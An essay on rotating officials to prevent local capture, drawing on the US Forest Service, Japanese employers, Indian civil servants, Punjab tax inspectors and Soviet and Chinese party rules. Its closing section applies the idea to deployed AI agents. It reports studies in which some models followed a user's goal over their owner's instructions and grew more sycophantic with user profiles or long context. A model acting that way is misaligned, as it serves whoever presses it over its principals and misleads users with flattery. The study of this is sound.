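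The agency could become the main influence in the life of a ranger's family too. The Forest History Society (2018) describes how rangers' wives sorted the mail, prepared reports and ran switchboards without pay in the agency's early years. A couple who moved to a new district might each do the same work there as before.

Kaufman called the result voluntary conformity. Rangers felt they had a great deal of discretion, and their superiors generally approved of how they used it.

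He could not measure how much of this came from the transfers. His five rangers were a tiny share of several hundred, and all of them worked under every device in the table. He had no comparison group of rangers who kept diaries and followed the manual but stayed in one district for twenty years. Men who hated moving had presumably left the agency, so those he met may have been unusually loyal to begin with. A 1970 study of the agency found that employees identified with it more the longer they had served, and that promotion mattered less than length of service. That fits a slow build-up of loyalty, but it doesn't separate the effect of moving from the effect of staying in the agency.

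This conformity had limits. Brown and Harris (1992), in *The United States Forest Service*, point out that Kaufman found rangers had effectively blocked three national policies, on federal control of private forestry, the deliberate burning of undergrowth, and buying land. The rangers resisted partly because the policies conflicted with their own values. Their similar training made them easier to direct, but it also meant that many of them could dislike the same order.

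### Local pressure after Kaufman

During the 1970s environmental groups grew stronger, ranchers and loggers organised against them, and both sides put pressure on rangers. In *Public Lands Politics*, Culhane (1981) studied how such groups influenced rangers and their counterparts at the Bureau of Land Management, which runs most other federal land in the West. In his concluding chapter he weighed three possible descriptions of these managers, which he called conformity, capture and multiple clientelism.

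In the last of these, a manager answers to several groups that want opposite things. If loggers demand a larger timber sale and hikers want none, he can cite each group's objections when he refuses the other. The balance between the groups gives him independence even if he never moves. An isolated ranger whose only neighbours were ranchers would not have it, so transfers may have mattered most where local groups wanted the same thing.

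By 1990 Culhane thought that managers arguably had "no freedom at all" to ignore pressure groups and follow their own values. New laws were partly responsible. The National Environmental Policy Act, signed at the start of 1970, made agencies analyse the environmental effects of their plans and involve the public. The National Forest Management Act of 1976 added public planning for each forest. In *Herbert Kaufman's Forest Ranger Thirty Years Later*, Tipple and Wellman (1991) describe the agency of the 1950s as a relatively closed system that these changes opened.

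Apple cites a 1995 study which found that "amenity coalitions", local groups that want scenery, wildlife and recreation protected, influenced planning decisions more than Congress or the agency's national office did. Kaufman's devices had not prevented this influence, and it isn't clear that they should have, since Congress had asked the agency to listen to the public.

### An agency captured by its own aims

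Other critics thought the devices had worked too well. Ben Twight and his colleagues analysed a 1981 survey of 400 district rangers and found that their views resembled those of loggers, ranchers and other commercial users, and were "strongly at odds with their environmental constituency". They blamed the agency's practice of hiring mostly from one profession, promoting from within and transferring people regularly, which they thought kept people who sympathised with environmental groups from rising.

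On this account a ranger could be free of local capture and still serve one side. He might refuse to do favours for the sawmill owner he met every week, yet approve the timber sale the owner wanted because the agency measured success in timber. A successor in the Argentine bank could recognise a bad loan, but the next ranger, if he also believed in cutting timber, would see nothing to report.

People from outside forestry were more likely to object. After the 1969 law, the Forest Service had to hire wildlife and fisheries biologists, who often challenged its decisions and traditions. Apple reports that colleagues sometimes took this for disloyalty, and that young biologists felt more torn between their profession and the agency than young foresters did. The biologists also had little prospect of leading the agency, since only one employee in 35 held a line position with authority over policy.

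The agency's rewards probably discouraged dissent as well. Employees surveyed in 1989 thought it should reward professional competence and care for healthy ecosystems most, but said that in practice it rewarded loyalty, meeting targets and promoting its image.

But Congress also wanted timber. It set harvest targets and controlled the budget, and its targets for the northern Rockies were well above what Forest Service professionals considered sustainable. If rangers cut too many trees because Congress told them to, the agency-wide bias came partly from obedience to their principal.

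This is a weak defence of the Forest Service, which was not free to do as it liked but had helped to shape the orders it followed. Its own staff wrote much of the law that governed it, including the 1960 act that required it to balance timber with other uses. It also controlled much of the information Congress used to make decisions. In 1990, 65% of the field officers Brown and Harris surveyed disagreed that the agency could do little to change the most important policies.

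### Rangers who changed their minds together

Twight and his colleagues saw little chance that the agency's attitudes would change. Brown and Harris tested this by asking a new sample of rangers and their direct superiors, the forest supervisors, 13 of the 1981 questions. The table shows rangers' average scores on five of the questions, where 1 means favourable and 5 unfavourable.

| Proposal | 1981 | 1990 |
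|---|---|---|
| Produce more wood | 2.35 | 3.91 |
| Allow more livestock grazing | 2.23 | 3.06 |
| Use herbicides | 1.96 | 3.02 |
| Use pesticides against insects | 2.04 | 2.85 |
| Provide more recreation | 2.23 | 1.77 |

Between 1981 and 1990, rangers went from favouring more wood production to opposing it. New recruits can't explain the whole change. The average ranger in 1990 had worked for the agency for 20.5 years, so most must already have been there in 1981, though not necessarily as rangers.

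Rangers and supervisors did not differ significantly on any question in 1981 or 1990, but the position they shared changed between those years. An organisation that transfers staff and promotes from within can therefore still change its aims, and these practices may help its people to change at about the same time.

This evidence is suggestive at best. Only 70 supervisors replied in 1990 and 57 in 1981, so the survey could have missed moderate differences. Most officers in both ranks were foresters, and supervisors had usually been rangers, so the two ranks might have agreed even without transfers. The public was also becoming more concerned about the environment. Brown and Harris had no comparison group of foresters whose employer didn't move them.

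New attitudes were not enough to change what happened in the forests. Brown and Harris noted that Congress still controlled the money and had not shifted it towards recreation and wildlife as the agency's plans proposed. Court rulings protecting the northern spotted owl forced much of the later fall in the annual timber cut, from a peak of 10 to 12 billion board feet to a few billion.

The Forest Service's experience is still a reason for a principal to be careful with rotation. If rotation works, officers will pursue the organisation's aims with less interference from local people, and just as faithfully when those aims are wrong. Local people are sometimes the first to notice such mistakes, so a principal who weakens their influence over officers needs some other way to hear from them, such as appeals, courts or staff from other professions.

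Officers who have learned to keep their distance may also find it hard to change their habits. Davenport, Anderson and colleagues write in *Reflections from USDA Forest Service Employees on Institutional Constraints* (2010) that forest managers have recognised the importance of relationships with communities since the early 1980s, but that building these relationships still depends largely on the commitment of individual supervisors and staff.

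The government may now be dismantling part of the system Kaufman described. Under a reorganisation announced in 2026, 15 state directors will each oversee the agency's operations in one or more states. The Center for Progressive Reform, an advocacy group that opposes the plan, says that political appointees will replace career staff in these roles. If so, rangers will answer to people who have not worked their way up through the same posts.

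### How Japanese employers move people

Large Japanese employers have relied on transfers even more heavily. A big company traditionally hires graduates each spring without promising them a particular job. The personnel department then moves them about every three to five years, between sections, offices and often cities. Workers can state a preference, but the company decides. It may give only a few weeks' notice, and many married men have moved without their families.

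National ministries work similarly. Each ministry recruits its own elite officials through a competitive examination and keeps them for most of their careers. They change posts about every two years and may serve in a policy bureau, a regional office, a prefectural government and an embassy. The personnel staff in the minister's secretariat plan these moves.

Japanese employers rotate staff for three main reasons, which people often treat as one. Rotation teaches employees the work, helps the employer learn about the employees, and weakens sectionalism, the tendency to put one's own department first. Fear of local capture is only a small part of the reason.

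### Learning the work

The labour economist Kazuo Koike spent much of his career comparing factories in Japan and abroad. He argued that experienced Japanese workers were valuable because they could handle changes and problems, such as a machine that starts making faulty parts. They learned this by moving through neighbouring jobs in one workshop and sometimes through related workshops. Someone who had worked at the previous stage of production could often guess what had gone wrong there.

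Koike thought these moves were narrower than outsiders supposed. Even graduate employees usually built their careers in one or two fields, such as accounting or sales, and moved among posts within them. The management writer William Ouchi had popularised the opposite view in 1981, describing Japanese generalists who gained their breadth through frequent rotation.

The economist Masahiko Aoki explained that this knowledge helped the whole company because workers who understand the next workshop's problems can settle a delay between the two workshops without calling in a manager. This saves time and lets the company react faster when customers want something different.

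Evidence from outside Japan partly supports these ideas. *The Adoption of Job Rotation* (Eriksson and Ortega, 2006) combined a survey of Danish private firms with official records on their employees. Firms that spent more on training were more likely to rotate people. In the 2003 draft, based on 1,605 firms, rotation was also more common in firms that used self-managed teams and quality circles (groups of workers who meet to solve production problems), as one would expect if rotation helps people coordinate without a manager.

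In the early 1990s, finance staff at a large American drug company told researchers that rotation had increased their knowledge. Those who moved more were also promoted somewhat more often, although the company rotated its better performers more in the first place.

### Learning who suits which job

Ortega (2001), in *Job Rotation as a Learning Mechanism*, modelled the second purpose by comparing a firm that rotates its employees with one that keeps each of them in a single job throughout their career. Rotating an employee lets the firm learn about more of her abilities, while keeping her in one job only adds to what it knows about the same few.

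As a made-up example, suppose a firm hires Aya and Ken without knowing what either is good at, and puts Aya in sales and Ken in accounts. In either job, each has an even chance of producing 10 or 6 units a year, regardless of how much they would produce in the other. The firm finds out which after they have spent a year in that job.

If the pair never swap, they will produce 16 a year on average. If they swap for the second year, the firm will see both arrangements and can then keep the better one. Each arrangement has a one-quarter chance of producing 20 a year, a one-half chance of producing 16 and a one-quarter chance of producing 12. The better of the two averages 17.5, a gain of 1.5 a year.

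If the swap loses 6 in output while they learn, the firm recovers the loss in four years. The gain is smaller when there is less uncertainty. If each person could produce only 9 or 7, the gain would be 0.75 a year, and recovery would take eight years. Ortega concluded that rotation is worth more when the firm knows less about its employees and jobs beforehand. A Japanese company that hires graduates without a job in mind and expects to keep them for decades has this uncertainty, and it has time to recover the lost output.

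A firm also learns about its jobs by moving people between them. If Aya sells little in Osaka, the cause may be her or the market. If Ken replaces her and also sells little, the firm has more reason to think the market is the cause.

A firm that made the swap only when the pair produced 12 in the first year would average 17 a year afterwards. It would get two thirds of the gain and pay for the swap only a quarter of the time. Learning about employees therefore justifies some movement, but it is a weaker argument for moving everybody on a schedule, though a scheduled move does avoid implying that an employee has done something wrong.

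Ortega argued that employer learning explained the evidence on rotation better than employee learning or the relief of boredom. The Danish results also favour employer learning, but less firmly than the published summary suggests. In 2006 Eriksson and Ortega rejected the boredom explanation and found support for both kinds of learning, "especially" the employer's. Rotation was more common in growing firms, firms that recruited nationwide and firms whose employees had served for less time, all cases in which an employer knows less about its people.

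Their 2003 draft reached a different conclusion about the employer's learning. It found no clear link between rotation and length of service, and firms that recruited internally or locally were more likely to rotate hourly workers. It also found more rotation in firms with more levels of rank, while the published article found more in less hierarchical firms. The later article supersedes the draft, but results that change this much probably depend on how the researchers set up the analysis.

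The survey also could not show which employees moved or how often. One firm in five rotated hourly workers, and only about 6% rotated salaried staff. For an hourly worker, rotation might mean changing machines during the day, which is very different from a posting to another city.

Evidence from Japan fits the model only partly. Kusunoki and Numagami (1998) followed engineers in one of the country's largest companies and found that they moved at much the same rate throughout their first fourteen years. An employer that was mainly trying to find out what people were good at would be expected to move them most in their early years. Those promoted faster moved more, which suggests that the company was also preparing future managers.

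### Loyalty to the firm or the ministry

Aoki also had an explanation for the third purpose. A company that lets workshops solve their own problems also gives them the chance to pursue their own interests, and top managers can't easily see when they do. In his account, large Japanese companies balanced this by having the personnel department decide transfers and promotions across the whole company, so a worker could not build a career by pleasing one foreman. Someone who expected to spend the next few years in another department also had less to gain from defending the present one.

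There is less evidence for this effect than for the other two. Eriksson and Ortega did not test it, and companies that rotate staff usually also control their pay and promotion centrally, so it is hard to tell whether rotation or central control reduces rivalry between departments.

Japanese ministries offer the clearest test, because their officials moved often but mostly within one ministry. Rivalry between ministries remained so strong that the Japanese have a common word for it, *tatewari*, or vertical division. In the 1980s, the Ministry of International Trade and Industry and the Ministry of Posts and Telecommunications fought over which would regulate new data networks. The negotiators on each side had spent years moving among their own ministry's bureaus and could expect that ministry to choose their next post.

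Ministries also lend officials to one another, but a borrowed official normally returns to the ministry that recruited her. Because that ministry still decides her promotion, she has good reason to defend its interests while she is away. Rotation thus seems to weaken loyalty to any unit smaller than the organisation that manages a person's career, and may strengthen loyalty to that organisation. In 2014 the Japanese government set up a Cabinet Bureau of Personnel Affairs to oversee about 600 senior appointments, partly to make top officials think beyond their own ministries.

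### Hiring for a particular job

Some Japanese companies have started moving away from this system. Around 2020, large employers such as Hitachi and Fujitsu expanded job-based employment, in which the company describes a post and looks for someone to fill it. Companies wanted specialists, particularly in computing, whose skills a general rotation might waste. Two-career couples were also less willing to accept a sudden transfer to another city.

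Since April 2024 the law has also required employers to tell new recruits which jobs and workplaces they might later be moved to. That month the Supreme Court ruled on the case of a technician in Shiga Prefecture whose employer had moved him to general office work after he had spent about 18 years making and adapting equipment for disabled people. The court held that an employer who has agreed with a worker to limit him to a particular kind of job cannot transfer him to another without his consent.

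Rotation continues despite these changes, and many companies still hire most of their graduates in the old way. But an employee who stays in one occupation can find similar work elsewhere, and her reputation among other specialists may matter to her as much as her employer's opinion. She is then like the Forest Service's biologists, who judged the agency by standards they had learned outside it.

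## Who controls the transfers

A Japanese personnel department decides where each employee works next. That kind of power is itself worth capturing. A politician who can transfer an official can get her to approve a contract without bribing her, because she knows he could move her if she refused. Rotation, which was meant to free her from local influence, then makes her dependent on him. In India, politicians have used transfers to control civil servants. Officials due to move also share an interest in ending the rule, and they may succeed if the person who made it needs their support. Soviet officials got rid of the rule that threatened to remove them.

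### New chief ministers in India

State politicians have few formal powers over the Indian Administrative Service. Most of its officers enter through a national examination, independent commissions set their pay, and the constitution prevents a state government from dismissing or demoting them. But a state can move an officer to another post within its borders. The state's top civil servant, who reports to the chief minister, signs the order.

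*Traveling Agents* (Iyer and Mani, 2012) traced the careers of 2,802 officers in 19 states between 1980 and 2004. Officers stayed in a post for 16 months on average and had a 53% chance of a transfer in any given year. District officers typically run the administration for about 1.5 million people, but only 56% of them spent more than a year in the job. The personnel ministry and a national pay commission had recommended three to five years.

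Short stays were already common in 1936, under British rule, when two thirds of district officers had been in their posts for less than a year. To isolate the influence of elected politicians, Iyer and Mani looked at what happened when a new chief minister took office. An officer's chance of a transfer that year rose by about five percentage points, and most of the extra moves came in the first four months. The rise was almost as large when the chief minister changed without an election, so states were probably not just delaying routine transfers until a scheduled election.

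A new chief minister seems to have wanted a loyal district officer mainly where he had no loyal local politicians. Where none of a district's local politicians belonged to his party, the officer's probability of being transferred rose by 13.8 percentage points. Where all of them did, it rose by only 3.7 points, which could be due to chance. If he had simply wanted officers he worked well with, he would have had no reason to treat the two kinds of district differently.

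An increase of five percentage points from 53% is still modest. Most transfers happened without a change of leader, and the data can't show how many of those a sitting chief minister ordered for political reasons.

### Skill or loyalty

Transfers can reward or punish officers because some posts are much better than others. Officers told Iyer and Mani that they valued departments such as finance, home affairs and irrigation. An officer who moves from finance to youth affairs keeps her rank and pay, but her colleagues regard the move as a demotion.

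Iyer and Mani assume that a politician cares about the part of an officer's work that serves his own supporters. In a made-up example, a loyal officer would build seven schools, all where the chief minister wants them. An abler officer would build ten where children most need them, but only six of those places would suit him. He appoints the loyal officer, and the district gets three fewer schools. If 60% of the abler officer's schools still suited him, she would have to build 12 before he preferred her.

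A junior officer can therefore build a career on skill or on loyalty. Officers who had ranked high in their intake more often chose skill. They spent more time in training and were more likely to win approval for senior posts in the national government. A new chief minister usually raised an officer's chance of being moved by five percentage points, but the rise was only a little over half as large for officers in the top 20 of their intake.

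Loyalty is harder to observe, so Iyer and Mani used caste as a stand-in in Uttar Pradesh and Uttarakhand, where parties appealed to particular castes. The same officer was about seven percentage points more likely to hold an important post when the chief minister's party drew its support from her caste. Sharing a caste doesn't prove loyalty, but it is hard to see why else it would matter. Over their careers, top-ranked officers held important posts no more often than the rest, so a recruit who wanted such posts had no clear reason to invest in skill.

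The harm to the public is less certain. Districts with more transfers around changes of chief minister reduced poverty more slowly from 1987 to 1999, but they did no worse on immunisation or road building. Iyer and Mani treat the poverty result as suggestive, because something else about a district could cause both frequent transfers and slower poverty reduction.

### The two-year minimum

A guaranteed minimum stay would take away much of this power, which many state governments did not want to lose. When the national government consulted them on a draft law, eleven states agreed to a two-year minimum for district officers and ten refused outright.

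In October 2013 the Supreme Court told the national and state governments to guarantee minimum stays and set up Civil Services Boards, according to Mehta's *Governance Shuffle* (2025). In 2014 the national government wrote a two-year minimum into the service's rules and required each state to have a board to review transfers made before the two years were up.

Two years later, Vaishnav and Khosla (2016) found in *Politician-Bureaucrat Ties Far More Complicated Than Perceived* that most states had stalled. Mehta, who heads an advocacy group, argues that little has changed since. Rajasthan moved 62 officers in June 2025, including 11 district heads. Mehta doesn't say how long each had served, so some of those moves may have been within the rule. In Telangana, the municipal administration department had four commissioners in a year, one of whom served for a month.

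He also cites a 2024 study in which key district officers stayed 1.3 years on average in Uttar Pradesh and 2.7 in Kerala. The Uttar Pradesh figure, about 16 months, matches Iyer and Mani's average for all posts before the rule existed. The comparison is rough because the jobs differ and the newer average may include years before 2014.

In 2023, after several officers complained of early transfers, a national tribunal ordered Kerala's government to stop moving officers without consulting its board, and the state had to reinstate some officers. The minimum tenure was enforceable there because officers could appeal to a body the chief minister did not control.

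Vaishnav and Khosla propose a "stability index", which would let a state move some officers early as long as the average stay in key posts remained above a set level. This allows for emergencies, but an average protects officers as a group better than it protects any one of them. If nine officers stay two and a half years and a tenth is moved after a month for refusing the chief minister, the average is still over two years.

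### A freeze on police transfers

Police officers in India face similar pressure. In 2005 the head of police in Rajasthan asked a team of researchers to help test reforms, and his senior officers included a ban on transfers among them. The senior officers thought police who expected to leave soon had little reason to learn about an area or earn residents' trust.

*Improving Police Performance in Rajasthan, India* (Banerjee, Chattopadhyay and colleagues, 2021) describes the trial, which covered 162 stations serving almost eight million people. A computer chose 125 stations where nobody was to move for at least two years, except for documented misconduct. Some of these stations also received other reforms. By the end, 21% of the staff in the 125 stations had moved anyway, compared with 32% in ordinary comparison stations.

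The freeze stopped only about a third of the moves it was meant to stop, although the head of the force supported it. Headquarters had to approve every transfer, which gave the policy some effect. But headquarters sometimes gave in to politicians who wanted particular officers moved and to lower-level staff who asked for moves of their own.

Station chiefs also had reasons to dislike the freeze, since they could no longer ask for different staff or leave a bad posting. Another reform took away their power to hand out duties by requiring a written rota. Inspectors from the research team found that 91% of the chiefs could produce one, but constables changed duties no faster than in other stations. A promised day off every eight days (or up to fifteen in small stations) shortened the wait between days off at first, but the improvement had gone by the fifth visit. Official records showed almost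 full compliance throughout.

The researchers had more success with a measure that did not depend on the chiefs, which was to send people posing as crime victims to the stations. Officers in comparison stations agreed to register 48% of these complaints at the first visit, and the rate was close to 75% at stations that had already received five visits.

The freeze did not make officers more likely to register these complaints or treat the callers more politely, but it did seem to help real victims. Where it was the only station-wide reform, the share of victims satisfied with the police rose by 14 to 28 percentage points, from a base of under 30%. People in these areas were also less afraid of the police. Banerjee and colleagues suggest that residents came to know the officers, and that changing officers' duties undid this by breaking their attachment to a neighbourhood.

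The explanation fits some of the results better than others. Fear fell in stations that combined the freeze with duty rotation and civilian observers, but not in stations that had only the freeze and duty rotation. The satisfaction figures also come from a few hundred crime victims. The trial gives stronger evidence that transfers are hard to stop than it does about the effects of stopping them.

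### Tax inspectors who chose their own posts

Another way to limit abuse is to assign posts by a published rule. Khan, Khwaja and Olken (2019) tested this in *Making Moves Matter* with the property tax department of Punjab, Pakistan. Each inspector covered a "circle" of 2,000 to 10,000 properties. The department moved about a third of inspectors every year, through an opaque process that politicians influenced.

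The researchers put the circles into random groups of about ten within the same city area, so that nobody would have to move house. They told the inspectors in some groups that at the end of the year they would choose their next circles in order of performance, measured by the percentage increase in tax revenue or, in some of these groups, in the assessed tax base. An inspector gained nothing by misstating his preferences, because he would get the circle he liked most of those still available when his turn came.

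The promise could affect inspectors' work only if they believed it. So the department drew the groups by computer in public, and before the first year it made such transfers in two extra groups to show it would keep its word.

Tax revenue in the comparison circles grew by 11.7% in the first year, and the growth rate in the chosen circles was 41% higher. In the second year, the growth rate under a newly chosen set of inspectors was 30% higher than in the comparison circles. An earlier trial in much the same area had paid cash bonuses for extra revenue. The bonuses raised revenue by about as much as the choice of posts did in its second year, but they almost doubled the wages of tax staff, while the choice of posts added nothing to the wage bill.

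The gain did not build up when the department repeated the scheme with the same inspectors. In the second year, circles that had been in the scheme only in the first year collected about 12% more than circles that had never been in it, circles that joined in the second year collected about 8% more, and circles in it for both years collected only about 4% more. These estimates are imprecise, but the gain from two years in the scheme was clearly smaller than the two one-year gains combined. Inspectors may have learned who wanted which circle and how hard they needed to work, or resented having to win the same post twice.

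The scheme removes favouritism from postings, but it could increase capture by taxpayers. At the start, 53% of inspectors ranked their own circle first, so a successful inspector could keep choosing to stay there. Collusion with taxpayers was widespread, and an inspector may want a circle partly for its bribes. The top performers preferred circles with fewer but more valuable properties. Bribes there seemed to be a smaller share of a property's value, but each bribe could still be larger because the properties were worth more.

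### Khrushchev's quotas

The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev tried to make turnover compulsory throughout the ruling party. In October 1961 the party adopted Rules that required a minimum share of each committee's members to be new at every regular election (Communist Party of the Soviet Union, 1961).

| Committee | Smallest share to replace | Limit on successive terms |
|---|---|---|
| Central Committee and its Presidium, the top leadership | One quarter | Three for Presidium members, "as a rule" |
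| Republics, territories and regions | One third | Three |
| Areas, cities and districts | One half | Three |
| Basic organisations, such as the party branch in a factory | One half | Three, but two for the secretary |

These shares set an upper limit on the average stay. If a committee of 100 replaces 25 members at each election and keeps its size, members serve four terms on average. Replacing a third gives an average of three terms, and replacing half gives two. Lower-ranking officials could therefore expect to serve fewer terms. Their terms were usually shorter as well, since congresses elected the Central Committee only about every four years and local elections were more frequent.

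The party could also re-elect leaders of "generally recognised prestige" beyond the limit if they won three quarters of the votes in a secret ballot, instead of the usual majority. Lower committees had a similar exemption. Soviet party elections were normally close to unanimous, so anyone with the leadership's support could easily win three quarters.

Local officials had good reason to resent this. A Qing magistrate or an Argentine loan officer who was rotated out of a post could usually expect another, but officials who lost their seats under the 1961 Rules were guaranteed only the chance to stand again at a later election. A full-time party secretary who lost his seat could lose his job, along with privileges such as better housing and access to special shops.

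### Khrushchev's fall

Officials whose careers Khrushchev had made less secure could vote on whether to keep him as leader. When most of the Presidium tried to remove him in June 1957, he appealed to the Central Committee, where regional party secretaries were a powerful group, and it kept him in office. In October 1964 his colleagues tried again, and the Central Committee accepted his removal.

In between he had introduced the quotas and, in 1962, split most regional party organisations into separate halves for industry and agriculture, which took away part of many secretaries' territory. Historians usually count both among the reasons for his fall, along with bad harvests, the Cuban missile crisis and his habit of making sudden decisions and insulting colleagues. The men who organised his removal were senior enough to expect an exemption from the quotas, so the quotas probably did more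 to deprive him of defenders than to give the plotters a motive.

The party removed the quotas and term limits at its next congress, in the spring of 1966, and kept only a general commitment to renewal and continuity. The Central Committee had not faced a regular election since the congress that adopted the quotas. The Presidium's limit of three terms, each about four years, was repealed before it could force anyone out. Only the lower committees were under the system long enough to be affected by it.

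### Stability of cadres

Khrushchev's successor, Leonid Brezhnev, promised officials "stability of cadres", meaning that those who did their jobs adequately could expect to keep them. Roughly half of the Central Committee's members kept their seats in 1961, and about four fifths did in 1966. The effect at the top can be seen in the average age of the Presidium, renamed the Politburo in 1966. These averages are based on the birth dates of the full members chosen after each congress.

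| Congress | Full members | Average age |
|---|---|---|
| 1961 | 11 | 60 |
| 1966 | 11 | 58 |
| 1971 | 15 | 61 |
| 1976 | 16 | 66 |
| 1981 | 14 | 69 |

The average age rose by 11 years in the 15 years after 1966, because most members stayed and grew older. Khrushchev's Presidium had not been young either. It included an 80-year-old, and his quotas had not had time to change its membership.

Local leaders also stayed in their posts. Sharaf Rashidov led the party in Uzbekistan from 1959 until he died in 1983. Investigators then found that officials there had for years reported cotton that nobody had grown and shared the money Moscow paid for it. The fraud needed the cooperation of farms, processing plants and party offices, and would have been harder to maintain if a stranger had taken over any of them every few years. Many Uzbeks thought the investigation was unfair because Moscow's impossible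 harvest targets had encouraged the false reports. Rashidov took office before the 1961 Rules and outlasted them, so Brezhnev's policy protected his network but did not create it.

Such networks were difficult to break later. In December 1986 Mikhail Gorbachev replaced Dinmukhamed Kunaev, who had led Kazakhstan's party for 22 consecutive years, with Gennady Kolbin, a Russian who had never worked there. Young people protested in the capital, and security forces violently suppressed the protests. A routine change of leader might have caused less anger, because people would have had less reason to see it as a judgement on Kunaev or on Kazakhs.

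### Short stays in China

China's Communist Party copied much of its structure from the Soviet one, but its provincial leaders now move far more often than Soviet regional leaders did under Brezhnev. According to the Taipei Times, Cheng Li of the Brookings Institution, a US research organisation, found that the average stay of provincial party chiefs fell from 4.5 years in 1985 to 1.6 in 2021, though their term is five years. For governors and mayors it fell from 2.5 years to 0.8.

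The newspaper doesn't say whether this is the length of completed postings or the time current officials had served so far. If it is the latter, completed postings would be roughly twice as long. The 2021 figure may also be unusually low because the party tends to reshuffle provincial posts before a national congress, and it held one in 2022. Neither point would explain a fall over several decades.

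Li attributes the recent acceleration partly to President Xi Jinping's campaign against corruption, which has also removed potential rivals. Fighting corruption and removing rivals are hard to separate. The party expelled Sun Lijun, a former deputy minister of public security, for "cultivating personal power and forming an interest group". That charge fits a captured official fairly well, but it would also fit anyone with enough allies to threaten Xi.

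Provincial leaders sit on China's Central Committee, as regional secretaries sat on the Soviet one, yet they have not removed Xi. One reason may be that he moves or prosecutes them individually. Khrushchev published his quotas, so thousands of officials knew in advance that they would lose their seats, which gave them a shared grievance. Officials who don't know which of them will go next find it harder to unite, and each has a reason to prove his loyalty.

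### What keeps a rotation rule in force

A rotation rule is more likely to last if the officials it moves cannot vote out whoever made it. Khrushchev needed the votes of his regional secretaries, unlike the Qing emperor, who did not depend on his magistrates for power. The rule's maker also needs some power over whoever issues the transfer orders. India's national institutions set a two-year minimum stay in a post, but state governments issued most of the orders and had much to lose by obeying it. Kerala's officers could enforce the minimum only because a tribunal outside the state ruled in their favor.

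Exemptions determine who bears the burden of the rule. If powerful people are exempt, everyone else sees the rule as imposed on them by their superiors, but if nobody is exempt, the ruler's closest allies may turn against it. China has settled this in the ruler's favour. In 2018 the legislature abolished the two-term limit on the presidency, while provincial leaders continued to change posts quickly. This arrangement may last as long as the ruler stays strong, but it does not prevent capture at the centre. A guaranteed next post reduces resistance with fewer drawbacks than an exemption, but the 1961 Rules did not offer one.

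Transferring officials automatically, by date or by lottery, leaves fewer chances to sell posts or threaten them with a move. But it also stops a principal from using good posts as rewards, a practice that raised revenue in Punjab. Exceptions that seem reasonable at the time tend to weaken automatic systems. The Qing assigned magistrates by lottery, for example, but governors won the right to fill the harder counties themselves.

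A maximum stay is also not enough, because a chief minister can obey it and still move an honest officer after a month. A minimum alone lets a friendly officer stay indefinitely. A rule with both, such as at least two years and at most five, would reduce output only slightly if the earlier arithmetic on posting lengths is roughly right. But someone would still choose the date within those three years, and an officer who wanted to stay would have a reason to please that person.

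## Where a deployed AI agent can be captured

The people who deal with an AI agent every day can talk it into serving them, even though it has no relatives in the district and nobody can threaten it with a bad posting. A company can record everything its agent writes, which no emperor could do with a magistrate, but it may not have anyone to read the record.

An AI agent is captured when its behaviour drifts away from the instructions of its developer or owner and towards the wishes of a particular user, counterpart or group of agents. If an agent gives every customer a discount from its first day, that is a fault rather than capture, and another copy of the same model would probably have it too.

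### The parts that can hold an attachment

An AI agent's local ties can be stored in several places, both inside and outside the model, whereas a human official's are mostly in his head.

A model's weights are the numbers it learned in training. Every running copy, or instance, uses the same weights, and ordinary conversation does not change them. The context is the text an instance can currently read, including the owner's standing instructions and the conversation so far. It disappears when the session ends unless it is saved. Agents with long jobs therefore keep notes outside the model, called persistent memory, and read them in later sessions.

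| Part | How long it lasts | How a local attachment could form |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Until the developer trains or releases a new version | The developer trains the model further on local conversations |
| Context | One session | A user presses, flatters or misinforms the agent |
| Persistent memory | Until someone deletes it | The agent records a user's opinions, or promises it made |
| Shared files and message boards | Often longer than any agent that writes in them | New agents read and follow what earlier ones wrote |
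| Access rights, such as a password or the power to set prices | Until someone withdraws them | They hold no attachment, but they limit what a captured agent can give away |
| People and other agents | As long as they keep their roles | They repeat the same requests to each new instance |

Access rights matter for the same reason that the power to transfer officials did in India. The more an agent can hand out, the more the people and other agents around it gain by winning it over. Like the clerks of a Qing county, they remain when the instance they have been dealing with is gone.

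### Telling capture from a fault in every copy

An owner can separate the two by giving a fresh instance the same instructions and request, but none of the agent's history. If the fresh instance also grants the discount, the cause is in the weights or the instructions. If only the original agent grants it, the cause is something in its history.

A user can capture some models with a single message, before they have had time to drift. *Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) describes a test in which the owner instructed an agent to invest for profit, but the user told it in the first message to minimise emissions instead. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini followed the owner in every run, but Gemini 2.5 Flash and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 mostly did not.

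Jain, Park and colleagues (2025) measured both effects at once in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*. Sycophancy is a model's tendency to flatter users or agree with them too readily. For two weeks, 38 American college students used a study chatbot in place of their usual one, making 90 queries each on average. The researchers then asked five models for advice on ten personal conflicts, adapted from forum posts whose readers had decided that the writer was in the wrong. They counted a reply as too agreeable if it did not even hint that the writer was at fault.

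Each model answered under three conditions: with no history, with a student's conversations in its context, and with a short profile of the student drawn from those conversations.

| Model | Too agreeable with no history | Change with conversations (percentage points) | Change with profile (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 | +33 |
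| GPT 4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 | +16 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 | No significant change |
| GPT 5.1 | 41% | No significant change | No significant change |

GPT 4.1 Mini was too agreeable mostly for reasons that were present before it saw the user's profile, while more than half of Gemini's problem appeared when the profile was added. GPT 5.1 shows that a model can read about a user without becoming more agreeable, although it was still too agreeable in 41% of cases.

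In three of the models, the profile had a larger effect than the conversations it was based on. The models may have been partly following instructions, because the prompt containing the profile also included an instruction to personalise answers. Another model judged the replies, and its judgments matched those of the majority of three human annotators 81.5% of the time.

Long text can make a model more agreeable even when the text contains nothing about the user. When Jain and colleagues filled the context with unrelated conversations of the same length, Gemini's rate rose by 9 points and Llama's by 15. This suggests that about 3 of Gemini's 12 points and 10 of Llama's 25 came from the particular student. The rest would not count as capture, since any long conversation would have produced it. Llama's figures are less reliable because it answered many of the long contexts with gibberish,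 and the researchers excluded those answers.

The students also rated political explanations from two of the models. The explanations moved closer to a student's own views only if the model had correctly inferred those views, and the shift was a quarter to half a point on a four-point scale. Models, like district officers, seem to need some local knowledge before they can lean towards local opinion.

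### Over a long conversation

Agreement also tends to grow within a single session. *FIGS* (2026) tested models in conversations with five user messages and had a judge cite one sentence from each conversation in which the model failed. Of the cited sentences, 31% came from the model's fifth reply and only 6% from its first, so a test with one question and one answer would have missed nearly all of them.

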